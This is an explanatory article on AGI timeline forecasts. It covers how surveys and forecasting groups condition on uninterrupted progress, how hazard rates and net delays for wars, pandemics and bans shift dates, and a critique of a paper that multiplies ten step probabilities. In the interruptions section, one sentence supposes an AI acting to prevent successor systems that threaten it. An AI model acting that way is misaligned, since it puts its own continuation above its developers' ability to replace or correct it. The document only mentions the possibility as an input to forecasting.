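# Interruptions, technical obstacles and missing breakthroughs as reasons for longer AGI timelines

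## What AGI forecasts assume about uninterrupted progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Researchers, forecasting groups and amateurs publish predictions of when it will arrive, called timelines. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates, with some chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and a larger chance by 2040. Most people quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

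Most forecasters reach their dates by extending present trends, and they often leave out outside events that could break those trends, such as a war, a pandemic, a financial collapse or a law that halts the research. Progress could also slow if present methods meet an unforeseen difficulty or if AGI needs a discovery nobody has made. These are all reasons to expect AGI later than the published dates. How much later depends partly on which of these risks the forecasters have already allowed for, and they differ a good deal on that.

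Forecasts also define AGI differently, so two forecasters who agree entirely about the technology can still give dates years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and researchers revised, defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at human level or better. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a stricter definition. It requires a commercial system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

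A median also doesn't show how long after that date AGI might arrive. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and puts its chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives no end date for the remaining 25%, and his median would be 2034 whether AGI in those cases came in the 2050s, in the 2150s or never. His reasons for dates past 2045 are unspecific, chiefly a residual worry that he is wrong about everything. Lopsided distributions like his are common, and some of the lopsidedness comes from the structure of the models. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, said on its blog that its distribution spreads out on the late side because the supply of computing power and of researchers grows more slowly further into the future.

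### From a trend to a date

One family of models starts from compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models and run experiments on them. Compute grows as firms buy more chips and better ones. Algorithmic progress works alongside it: improved methods get the same result from less compute. Forecasters multiply the two into a single quantity, effective compute, and ask when it will reach the level they think AGI needs. If compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, then effective compute reaches *R* times today's level after

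years = log *R* / log(*c* × *a*).

With the illustrative values *c* = 4, *a* = 3 and *R* = 10,000, the formula gives 3.7 years. A war or a ban could change this result only by lowering *c* or *a*, so a forecaster who holds both constant is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that no such event will slow progress.

AI researchers think progress depends substantially on several inputs. In a large survey reported in the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked respondents to imagine the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought each reduction would have slowed AI substantially. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have had the largest effect, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the smallest. Interruptions other than a chip shortage could therefore also slow progress.

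Other forecasters extrapolate what AI systems can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. Getting from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, so if the horizon doubled every six months (again an illustrative rate), a model would reach eight hours in mid-2027. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, which would make the extrapolated date earlier, about January 2027. Both groups expected a later date than this simple extrapolation,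 but their medians don't show whether they expected obstacles or interruptions, or just distrusted the trend.

The method also requires choosing an end point. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project set the horizon for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, at roughly 125 years of human work. A reader replied that a horizon of one month might already be superhuman. If the horizon doubles every six months, those two thresholds are about five years apart even if nothing interrupts progress, though the project expects the doublings to speed up, which would narrow the gap. Individual abilities can also improve suddenly while overall performance rises smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, and it notes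 that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

### The conditions behind three forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the survey that journalists cite most often for the views of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version October 2025) describes the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The central question was about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical work, so it goes beyond AGI as defined above. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and on that basis gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

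A world war would plainly count as a disruption of "scientific activity", but the condition's wording leaves open whether a ban on large training runs would, or a blockade that cuts off chips but leaves the laboratories open. Like the condition, the statistical method raises the forecast probability that such machines will arrive. Each respondent supplied three pairs of year and probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set, then averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so a respondent who suspects that such machines will never exist appears in the results as someone who expects them very late.

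Researchers were also asked, without the condition, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date from 774 answers was 2116, 69 years later than the date with the condition. Very little of that gap can safely be attributed to expected disruption. For disruption to explain all of it, researchers would have to think a collapse of science lasting most of a century quite likely. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested that expected disruption could conceivably explain the difference, but they also wrote that they did not know the cause. The occupations question followed others about truck drivers, surgeons and further jobs, which may have led people to give later dates. The survey is also sensitive to wording. Respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for years put machine intelligence 17 years off, while those given fixed years and asked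 for probabilities put it 34 years off. The gap persists in the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the two dates as 2042 and 2098.

The AI Futures Project did not make its own condition explicit until August 2026, when it announced that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government intervening to slow it. The group admitted that it had been unclear before. Its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but its members had not thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. The group's dates from before and after the announcement may therefore represent different quantities. The condition also excludes more than the one in the AI Impacts survey, since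 it rules out even a mild regulation that delays developers by a few months.

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from its users, does not ask them to assume uninterrupted progress. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) stays open until December 2199, and its range has no upper limit, so users can put probability on later dates. Metaculus' *question writing* guidelines recommend open bounds where there is even a small chance of an outcome beyond the range. The question therefore counts "never" together with "after 2199". *FOReCAst dev.jsonl*, a file of past forecasting questions, uses the same convention when it records the release date of George R. R. Martin's unfinished novel *The Winds of Winter* as "above_upper_bound".

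The question allows for AGI never arriving, but users give that little probability. In February 2025 the median on Metaculus was April 2030, and only 1.7% of the probability lay beyond 2199. That 1.7% has to cover human extinction before AGI, a permanent ban, the chance that AGI is impossible, and AGI arriving after 2199. Users probably did not weigh these possibilities carefully. None of them will be alive when the question closes, and they lose no points for ignoring extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Some users do consider interruptions short of extinction. On a related question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), users have listed a Chinese war over Taiwan, delays in connecting to the power grid and export controls among the relevant factors.

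### Why forecasters leave interruptions out, and what readers do with the result

There are decent reasons to ask AI researchers for forecasts that assume uninterrupted progress. As Grace and colleagues concede, these researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's course. An unconditional date would mix their amateur guesses about war with their professional judgement about machine learning, and nobody could separate the two afterwards. If the forecast assumes no interruption, someone who understands war can account for that risk later.

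Conditional forecasts are also useful to decision-makers. An official considering limits on AI development needs to know what would happen without them, and a forecast that already averages over her possible choices is little help. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment plan, strategy or diplomatic agreement. The AI Futures Project gave a similar justification in August, saying that its conditional dates are more informative than guesses at various levels of slowdown would be.

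The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* accepts that a model may reasonably leave out shocks of this sort, but argues that forecasters should flag the omission and, if the chance of such shocks is significant, estimate it. It says AI forecasters had rarely done either, and names the AI Futures Project, which had not yet issued its clarification. Flagging the omission is easier than estimating the chance of a shock, because it takes only a sentence. Assuming uninterrupted progress does no harm if somebody eventually accounts for the interruptions, but few AI forecasters have the knowledge to estimate how likely they are.

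Accounts of these forecasts often omit the condition that progress continues uninterrupted. TIME (2024) kept it, introducing the AI Impacts results with "If science keeps progressing smoothly". PYMNTS left it out of its headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. Sarma and colleagues also give 2047 as the survey's median without mentioning disruption, in a document meant to help officials interpret forecasts.

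The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Reporting that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore leaves out the 20% chance that most panellists won't agree before 2100. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians taken over different answers, but it is about seven years later than the headline date.

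Readers also mistake scenarios for forecasts. Many took *AI 2027* to be its authors' median forecast. The AI Futures Project has had to explain that when the scenario came out, one author's median was 2028 and another's was in the early 2030s.

### Three reasons for a later date

An interruption is an event outside the research that stops or slows AI progress, temporarily or permanently. For example, if China invaded Taiwan and the island's chip factories stopped production, AI laboratories elsewhere would lose much of their supply of new computing power.

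A technical obstacle is a difficulty within the current approach to AI that slows progress below its trend. For example, Astral Codex Ten suggests that improving AI may be much harder at the top of the human range than at the bottom, because fewer examples of top-level work exist to train on. Progress would then slow even if nothing outside interfered and developers spent as much as they had planned.

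A breakthrough here means a new method that AGI would require and that scaling or refining current methods would not produce. The usual candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, as an employee does on the job. Current systems rely on written notes to themselves instead, and Alexander thinks such workarounds may not be enough. The AI Futures Project expects continual learning to arrive shortly before AGI, perhaps in 2029 or 2030, and sees it as a milestone on the current path. If that is right, continual learning is part of ordinary algorithmic progress and adds no delay. But extrapolating the trend won't show when it will arrive if it depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

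The same shortage can be an interruption or an ordinary limit on growth, depending on its cause. If laboratories cannot get enough chips because a war has closed the factories, the shortage is an interruption. If the factories are running at full capacity and orders have outgrown them, it is an ordinary limit, of the kind Alexander may have in mind when he mentions a world compute bottleneck around 2028. A laboratory waiting for chips would notice no difference, but forecasters have to model the two cases differently. When demand exceeds capacity, they can use factory plans and order books to estimate how much growth will slow, and include the result in the factor *c* of the formula above. A war does not fit into a steady growth rate, so they have to estimate its hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that it breaks out given that it has not done so yet, and how long the damage would last.

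The classification also helps avoid counting a delay twice. The AI Impacts respondents had to exclude only major disruption, so their 2047 date already reflects any doubts they had about training data or missing methods. Much the same is true of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and some of its forecasters move their dates later still to allow for unknown faults in the model. Adding ten years to either forecast because AGI may need new algorithms therefore probably counts part of the delay twice. Adding years for a war is legitimate in both cases, but the Metaculus date may already include some allowance for war.

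## How a possible interruption changes a forecast

To add years for a war, a forecaster starts from its hazard rate, *h*. In the simplest model *h* stays the same every year, so a long quiet spell makes an interruption neither overdue nor less likely. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is e^(−*hn*), and the chance of at least one interruption is therefore

1 − e^(−*hn*).

She also needs the net delay, *d*, which is how many years later AGI arrives once any catching up is over. On average *h* × *n* interruptions occur during *n* years of progress, and each costs *d* years, so

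expected delay = *h* × *d* × *n*.

The table uses a hazard rate of 2% a year and a net delay of five years, both illustrative.

| Years of progress AGI needs | Chance of at least one interruption | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 18% | 1 year |
| 25 | 39% | 2.5 years |
| 50 | 63% | 5 years |

The delay is the same proportion of the forecast in every row, because each year of progress takes 1.1 calendar years on average, but it is ten times as long in the bottom row as in the top one. A forecaster who expects AGI in 25 or 50 years can't ignore interruptions of this kind. One who expects it in five years more or less can, since her uncertainty about the technology is surely greater than six months.

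Published forecasts now fall near both ends of that range. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which comes close to AGI, will arrive before 2028. Their post is dated 10 November 2026, less than 14 months before the end of 2027. The rates in the table give a 2% chance of an interruption in that time and an expected delay of six weeks. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 expected AGI in 2050, about 24 years away, if it arrives this century. Over 24 years, the same rates give a 38% chance of an interruption and an expected delay of 2.4 years.

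How much interruptions matter therefore depends first on how fast AI is advancing, and outsiders can't fully check the newest evidence on that. METR's report on the pace of progress at the AI developer Anthropic influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other single factor, but Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

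An expected delay also averages over very different futures. If AGI needs exactly 25 years of progress, there is a 61% chance of no interruption, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of two or more. The mean delay is 2.5 years, but the most likely delay is zero, and the median arrival date doesn't move. Few forecasters are that sure how much progress AGI needs. When a forecast spreads over several decades, interruptions push some arrivals from just before the median date to after it, which moves the median later by roughly the expected delay.

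### Where a hazard rate comes from

Forecasters often begin by counting past events. Seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that each of various catastrophes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They counted four such natural pandemics in the past hundred years, which gives a chance of 4% a year, or 1 − 0.96^10 = 33.5% over a decade. Their combined estimate was lower, at 22%, and they noted among other things that treatments have improved.

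To use the 22% in the formulas above, a forecaster has to convert it back to a yearly rate of −ln(1 − 0.22) / 10, or about 2.5%. Yearly rates for independent events can be added together, unlike ten-year chances. Samotsvety put war at 23% on the same scale. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 40%, not the 45% that comes from adding 22% and 23%.

Even 2.5% a year is too high a hazard rate for an interruption to AI, because one of the four pandemics in the count is HIV/AIDS, which didn't stop AI research. The forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that a pandemic of that size would stop the research, which is mostly a matter of judgement. But if she adds up only the dangers she can name, her total will probably be too low. Samotsvety gave 21% to catastrophes not on its list, almost as much as it gave to war.

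Counting past events works badly for rare ones. Samotsvety estimated the rate of solar storms as strong as the one in 1859, the last of that size. In one method, 165 years without another such storm imply an even chance of one in the next 165, or 4.1% a decade. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary year with a storm and one without to the record, gives 11.3%. The researcher David Roodman extrapolated from the sizes of more recent storms and got 0.7%. Expected delay is proportional to *h*, so the choice of method alone can change it sixteenfold.

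If a forecaster can't decide between two interruption rates, she can use their average in the formula for expected delay but not in the formula for the chance of an interruption. Suppose she finds 0.5% and 3.5% a year equally plausible. Their average, 2%, would give a 63% chance of an interruption within 50 years. The correct figure is 52%, the average of the chances at each rate (22% and 83%). It is lower because some interruptions in the high-rate case happen in futures that have already had one, so they don't raise the chance of having at least one.

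### Why net delay differs from the length of the interruption

Work on AI seldom stops altogether during an interruption, and afterwards it may run faster or slower than before. Suppose progress runs at a fraction *r* of its normal speed for *L* years, then at *s* times normal speed for *m* years, and then returns to normal. The net delay is

*d* = *L* × (1 − *r*) + *m* × (1 − *s*).

If large training runs were banned for three years, factories would still make chips and researchers would still find ideas they could test on small models, so progress might continue at half speed and fall 1.5 years behind. When the ban ended, developers would have a stock of unused chips and ideas not yet tried on large models. If progress then ran 25% faster than normal for two years, they would recover half a year, leaving a net delay of one year.

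A war, by contrast, could delay progress for longer than the war itself lasts. If a two-year war halts progress and also destroys factories, scatters research teams and bankrupts their employers, progress might run at half speed for four years after the fighting stops. The total delay would be four years, two from the war and two from the slow recovery. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the delay depends less on the length of an interruption than on what happens to the inputs to progress, such as factories and research teams.

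An interruption may slow progress permanently. If it cut the speed of progress to 80% of normal, each remaining year of work would take 1.25 years. The delay would be five years with 20 years of work left, and one year with four left. Longer timelines have a larger expected delay because they leave both more time for an interruption and more work for it to slow down. At a hazard of 2% a year, the expected delay from such an event is roughly three weeks on a five-year timeline and 1.6 years, or about 25 times as long, on a 25-year one.

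Net delay can be negative. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks, and Rose Hadshar worked with the institute to summarise the forecasting teams' arguments about AI. One team noted that a war might halt progress but might equally start an arms race that speeds it up. Another thought a catastrophe unrelated to AI could set humanity back by years or decades. Plausible values for *d* therefore run from below zero to several decades, which probably makes *d* harder to estimate than *h*.

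### Catastrophes that end progress for good

A terminal catastrophe, such as human extinction, ends technological progress permanently, so it reduces the probability that AGI is ever developed. The calculation has to track how much of that probability remains. It cannot treat the catastrophe as a net delay, because an infinite *d* in the formula would make the expected delay infinite however small the risk.

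Medical statisticians have a method for this, because a patient who dies of heart disease can't develop breast cancer later. They call the two events competing risks. *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes each patient as starting in one state and leaving it for one of two end states, each with its own hazard. *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* gives the general formula: at each moment, multiply the hazard of the event of interest by the chance that neither event has happened yet, and add up the results over time. If AGI has a constant hazard *a* and terminal catastrophe a constant hazard *c*, this becomes

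chance of AGI by year *t* = *a* / (*a* + *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *c*)*t*)).

Suppose AGI arrives at a rate of 5% a year and terminal catastrophe at 0.5%. As *t* grows, the last factor in the formula approaches 1, so the chance that AGI ever arrives is 0.05 / 0.055, or 91%. Without the catastrophe, the median wait for AGI would be ln 2 / 0.05 = 13.9 years. With it, the chance of AGI having arrived reaches 50% after 14.5 years, about eight months later.

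The mean wait, by contrast, gets shorter. Without the catastrophe it is 1 / 0.05 = 20 years. Among the futures in which AGI does arrive, it is 1 / 0.055 = 18.2 years, although the research goes no faster. This is because slow futures are exposed to catastrophe for longer. Catastrophe comes first 2.5% of the time where AGI would take five years, and 18% of the time where it would take 40. It therefore removes more of the slow futures, which lowers the average wait among those that remain.

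The next table keeps the risk of catastrophe at 0.5% a year and varies the hazard for AGI. The arrows in the last two columns show how each number changes when the risk of catastrophe is included.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance AGI ever arrives | Median wait, in years | Mean wait if AGI arrives, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 3.5 → 3.5 | 5 → 4.9 |
| 5% | 91% | 13.9 → 14.5 | 20 → 18.2 |
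| 2% | 80% | 34.7 → 39.2 | 50 → 40 |
| 1% | 67% | 69.3 → 92.4 | 100 → 66.7 |

A risk of interruption that hardly affects a short timeline adds 23 years to the median of a very long one. If interruption were as likely as AGI in any given year, AGI would have only an even chance of ever arriving, and there would be no median date. The dates in the last column assume that AGI arrives. A higher risk of interruption makes them earlier, as faster AI progress would, so they can mislead when given without the chance of arrival.

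As the chance that AGI never arrives rises, a forecast loses its late percentiles before it loses its median. The 2022 tournament asked forecasters for the date by which they were 95% sure that an advanced AI system, defined by four tests, would exist. One team recorded the argument that the answer should be "never", because the chance of human extinction over such a long period exceeds 5%. That conclusion follows if the risk is that high, because no date is then late enough to be 95% sure. The same is true in the example with 5% and 0.5%, where AGI never arrives in 9% of futures. The superforecasters' median answer was 2120, so most of them evidently put the risk lower or didn't make this adjustment.

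### Converting a published forecast

The correction needed to make a conditional forecast unconditional depends on the condition. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume no major disruption, so converting its date requires a hazard rate and a net delay. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive if it arrived before 2100. Panellists could therefore include futures with disruptions, such as a ten-year war, as long as AGI still arrived in time. Converting their forecast requires only *p*, the probability that AGI arrives before 2100. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional distribution reaches a cumulative probability of 0.5 / *p*.

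For the institute's experts, whose *p* is 80%, the earlier straight-line calculation between 2050 and 2065 gave a median of about 2057. A lognormal curve, which gives more weight to early dates, gives 2056. The median depends more on *p* than on the shape of the curve. With a straight line, it is 2053 if *p* is 90% and 2063 if *p* is 70%. If *p* were below 50%, the median would fall after 2100 or not exist.

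The same multiplication applies to the other dates. A 25% chance by 2039, given arrival, becomes a 20% chance outright, and the 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising a forecast with two dates, one by which the event is unlikely and one by which it is probable. Summarised this way, the institute's experts think AGI unlikely by 2039 (20%) and probable by 2100 (80%). This is a better summary than either 2050 or 2057 because it doesn't depend on interpolation and doesn't leave out the remaining 20%.

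That 20% covers interruptions, but also AGI arriving after 2100, AGI proving impossible, and a panel that still disagrees in 2099 about whether a system meets the institute's demanding definition. Attributing all of it to war and catastrophe would greatly overstate how likely the panel thinks those are.

The conversion also treats the panel as one person, though perhaps no panellist gave both 80% and 2050. In a panel of three, for example, Anna might give a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional median of 2035, Ben 80% and 2060, and Carla 40% and 2050. The panel medians are 80% and 2050, as in the real survey, so the conversion would give about 2057. But Anna's unconditional median is soon after 2035, Ben's is later than 2060, and Carla has none before 2100 because she gives AGI less than a 50% chance by then. The median of the three is Ben's, so the conversion gives too early a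 date.

Experts on the real panel disagree enough for this to matter. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. Converting each panellist's forecast separately and then taking the median solves the problem, but it requires the individual answers.

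The conversion adds seven years, which is probably less than the error in the forecast itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. This record gives some reason to think that the panel's starting date is too late, though 18 months can't settle what will happen by 2050.

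### Hazards that change over time and depend on AI

A constant hazard rate is convenient, but forecasters don't expect the rate to stay constant. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. These figures imply a hazard of about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year until 2050, and 0.02% a year for the rest of the century. When the rate changes, the sum of each year's hazard replaces *hn* in the first formula. This is no harder to calculate, but the forecaster has to supply a separate rate for every period.

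A hazard that depends on AI progress is harder to deal with. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, the same experts put the probability of the catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, and the last figure is five times the one for slow progress. In the rapid scenario, though, AGI has already arrived by about 2030, because the institute describes rapid progress as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Only a catastrophe before AGI arrives could delay it, and the probability of that is at most 1%.

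This dependence also violates an assumption of the usual statistics. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains that the standard method for estimating when an event will happen assumes that whatever removes people from the study is unrelated to the timing of that event. The formula for terminal catastrophe above makes much the same assumption about futures. If catastrophe is most likely in the futures where AI is advancing fastest, it removes early arrivals of AGI as well as late ones, and the mean wait among the remaining futures does not necessarily fall.

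A forecaster also can't find the net delay of a war by comparing AGI dates in futures with a war and futures without one. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, and put the chance of a war that kills over a million people in a year at about 60% if superintelligence arrives and 25% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, superintelligence then has about a 62% chance of arriving within the decade if there is such a war and 26% if there isn't. The forecaster expected superintelligence to destabilise the world and so lead to war, so the difference doesn't mean that war makes superintelligence more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting, because people who ask what will happen if an event occurs usually want to know what the event would cause.

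One interruption can also cause another. A war can bring on a financial crisis or spread a disease, and Samotsvety notes that an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under three of its headings. Suppose interruptions still average 2% a year but always come in pairs. The chance of at least one within 25 years falls from 39% to 22%, because the same expected number of interruptions is grouped into half as many occasions. The expected delay stays at 2.5 years if the delays in each pair add up, but it is concentrated in fewer futures with longer delays. If the delays overlap, the expected delay shrinks, because a financial crisis can't close a factory that a war has already closed.

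A forecast can change the chance of an interruption. Lifland and colleagues responded to their own 2027 dates by calling for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments and companies come to accept those dates, they become more likely to slow development deliberately in the same months when a constant hazard of 2% a year implies almost no chance of interruption. The six-week expected delay calculated above would then be too small, by an amount that depends on how likely such a pause is and how long it would last.

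## The argument that many steps must all succeed

Few forecasters have put a separate probability on each interruption that could delay AGI. The most explicit attempt is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They listed ten things that would all have to go right, estimated a probability for each and multiplied them to get 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a physicist with a strong record in forecasting competitions, worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

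The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI". They took it to include physical work, set the cost limit at $25 an hour, and required large-scale use by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person, able to advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers, would not count if it needed enormous computing power to run.

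| What must happen by 2043 | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in bulk | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
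| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The five technical estimates multiply to 1.1%, and the five for interruptions multiply to 38%. The technical steps therefore lower the total much more than the interruptions do, and a reader who ruled out every interruption would still get only 1.1%. The cost estimate alone cuts the total to about a sixth of what it would otherwise be.

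Much of the pessimism also comes from the definition of AGI. Without the steps for cost, robots and mass production, the two remaining technical steps have a 24% chance of both succeeding, or 9% after accounting for interruptions. That is roughly the chance, on the same estimates, of AGI at any price, which is closer to what most people mean by the term.

### Where the technical estimates came from

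For algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at four problems that ought to be far easier than AGI: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with 302 neurons. All four had taken much longer than experts predicted. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but by 2022 there was a worldwide shortage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that something fundamental was missing, but thought researchers had a fair chance of finding it within 20 years.

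The estimate for learning is based on the fact that people acquire most skills by trial and error. A faster computer doesn't help an AI chef much, because each soufflé has to bake before the chef can improve the next one. If AGI had to learn a profession at human speed, training would take 20 to 30 years and miss the deadline. To train it faster, developers would need realistic simulations, huge recordings of people at work, or many copies learning in parallel and sharing what they learn.

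To estimate the cost, they started with the human brain, which they thought performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. Matching that on the chips of 2023 would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expected chips to become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, which is not nearly enough to get below $25 an hour, so AGI would also have to need much less computation than a brain. They didn't know how much it would need, so they spread the probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more, and combined these with their chip forecast to get 16%. Because this grid of possibilities is coarse, combinations that come out at exactly $25 an hour account for almost 10% of the probability, and counting them as successes would raise the estimate to about 25%.

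A robot costing $200,000 and lasting 20,000 hours would add $10 an hour to the cost of AGI labour. The pair thought that price was achievable. They were less sure that enough robots could be made, since AGI doing a tenth of the world's work might need 40 million new ones a year.

The estimate for chips and power also gives equal weight to each of seven levels of need. These range from under 100,000 silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to over a billion. The odds of meeting the need fall from 98% at the lowest level to less than 1% at the highest, and average 46%.

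### How they estimated the interruptions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present their figures for regulation and AI-caused delay as guesses. They point out that societies have held back other technologies, including human cloning and nuclear power, and that machines able to think and talk would make people fear for their jobs and governments fear for their security. They still expect the economic benefits to outweigh these fears. AI might cause a delay by warning people that further development was dangerous, or by acting to prevent successors that threatened it. Together, the two guesses give a 37% chance of missing the deadline, which is higher than the chance from war.

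The war estimate is the product of a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline. Most of the 40% comes from Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips were made. Six superforecasters had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which becomes 36% over fifteen years at a constant rate. The pair also cite a figure of 71%, but they reached it by mistakenly treating the share of experts who predicted a conflict in the coming year as the probability of one. They leaned towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then adjusted upwards because a country about to lose its exports and military standing to a rival's AGI might attack first.

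For pandemics, they multiplied two 95% chances of avoiding derailment, one for natural outbreaks and one for engineered ones. Published research suggested a 1% chance each year of a natural pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over 20 years. They cut this to a 5% chance of derailment because AI would help develop countermeasures and many pandemics would do too little damage or come too late. Expert forecasts implied a 2% to 6% chance of a severe engineered pandemic over the same period. Some of those would not delay AGI, but better biotechnology would make engineered pandemics more likely, so they again settled on a 5% chance of derailment.

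The depression estimate is the simplest. The Great Depression was arguably the only one in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology: patent applications fell by over 40% and didn't regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. One such event in 200 years implies a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years. They assumed that half of such depressions would push AGI past 2043, which gives a 5% chance of derailment.

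### Whether multiplying the steps is fair

Ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance at each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite this example but say they avoided the mistake. As evidence, they apply the same method to 2100 and get 41%.

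That result shows that the method can produce a high number, but not that the estimates for 2043 are unbiased. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If the true probability of every step were halfway between its estimate and 100%, the final probability would be 12%, thirty times higher. Businesses multiply probabilities in the same way to predict how many website visitors will buy something, but they have data on each stage, while nobody has data on how often civilisations invent AGI algorithms.

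Each probability must assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded, which is hard to keep in mind. The depression estimate uses the historical rate, even though the earlier steps already put AI on course to do nearly all human work cheaply. The problem is clearer in the chip estimate, which should assume that AGI runs for under $25 an hour. Within that limit, on the paper's figures, running enough AGI to do a tenth of human work would take at most about 30 million wafers. Yet the estimate gives a three-in-seven chance that AGI needs 100 million or more. Training could need that many only because the paper allows for the equivalent of about a thousand full training runs a year. Removing the three levels at or above 100 million wafers raises the estimate from 46% to 79%.

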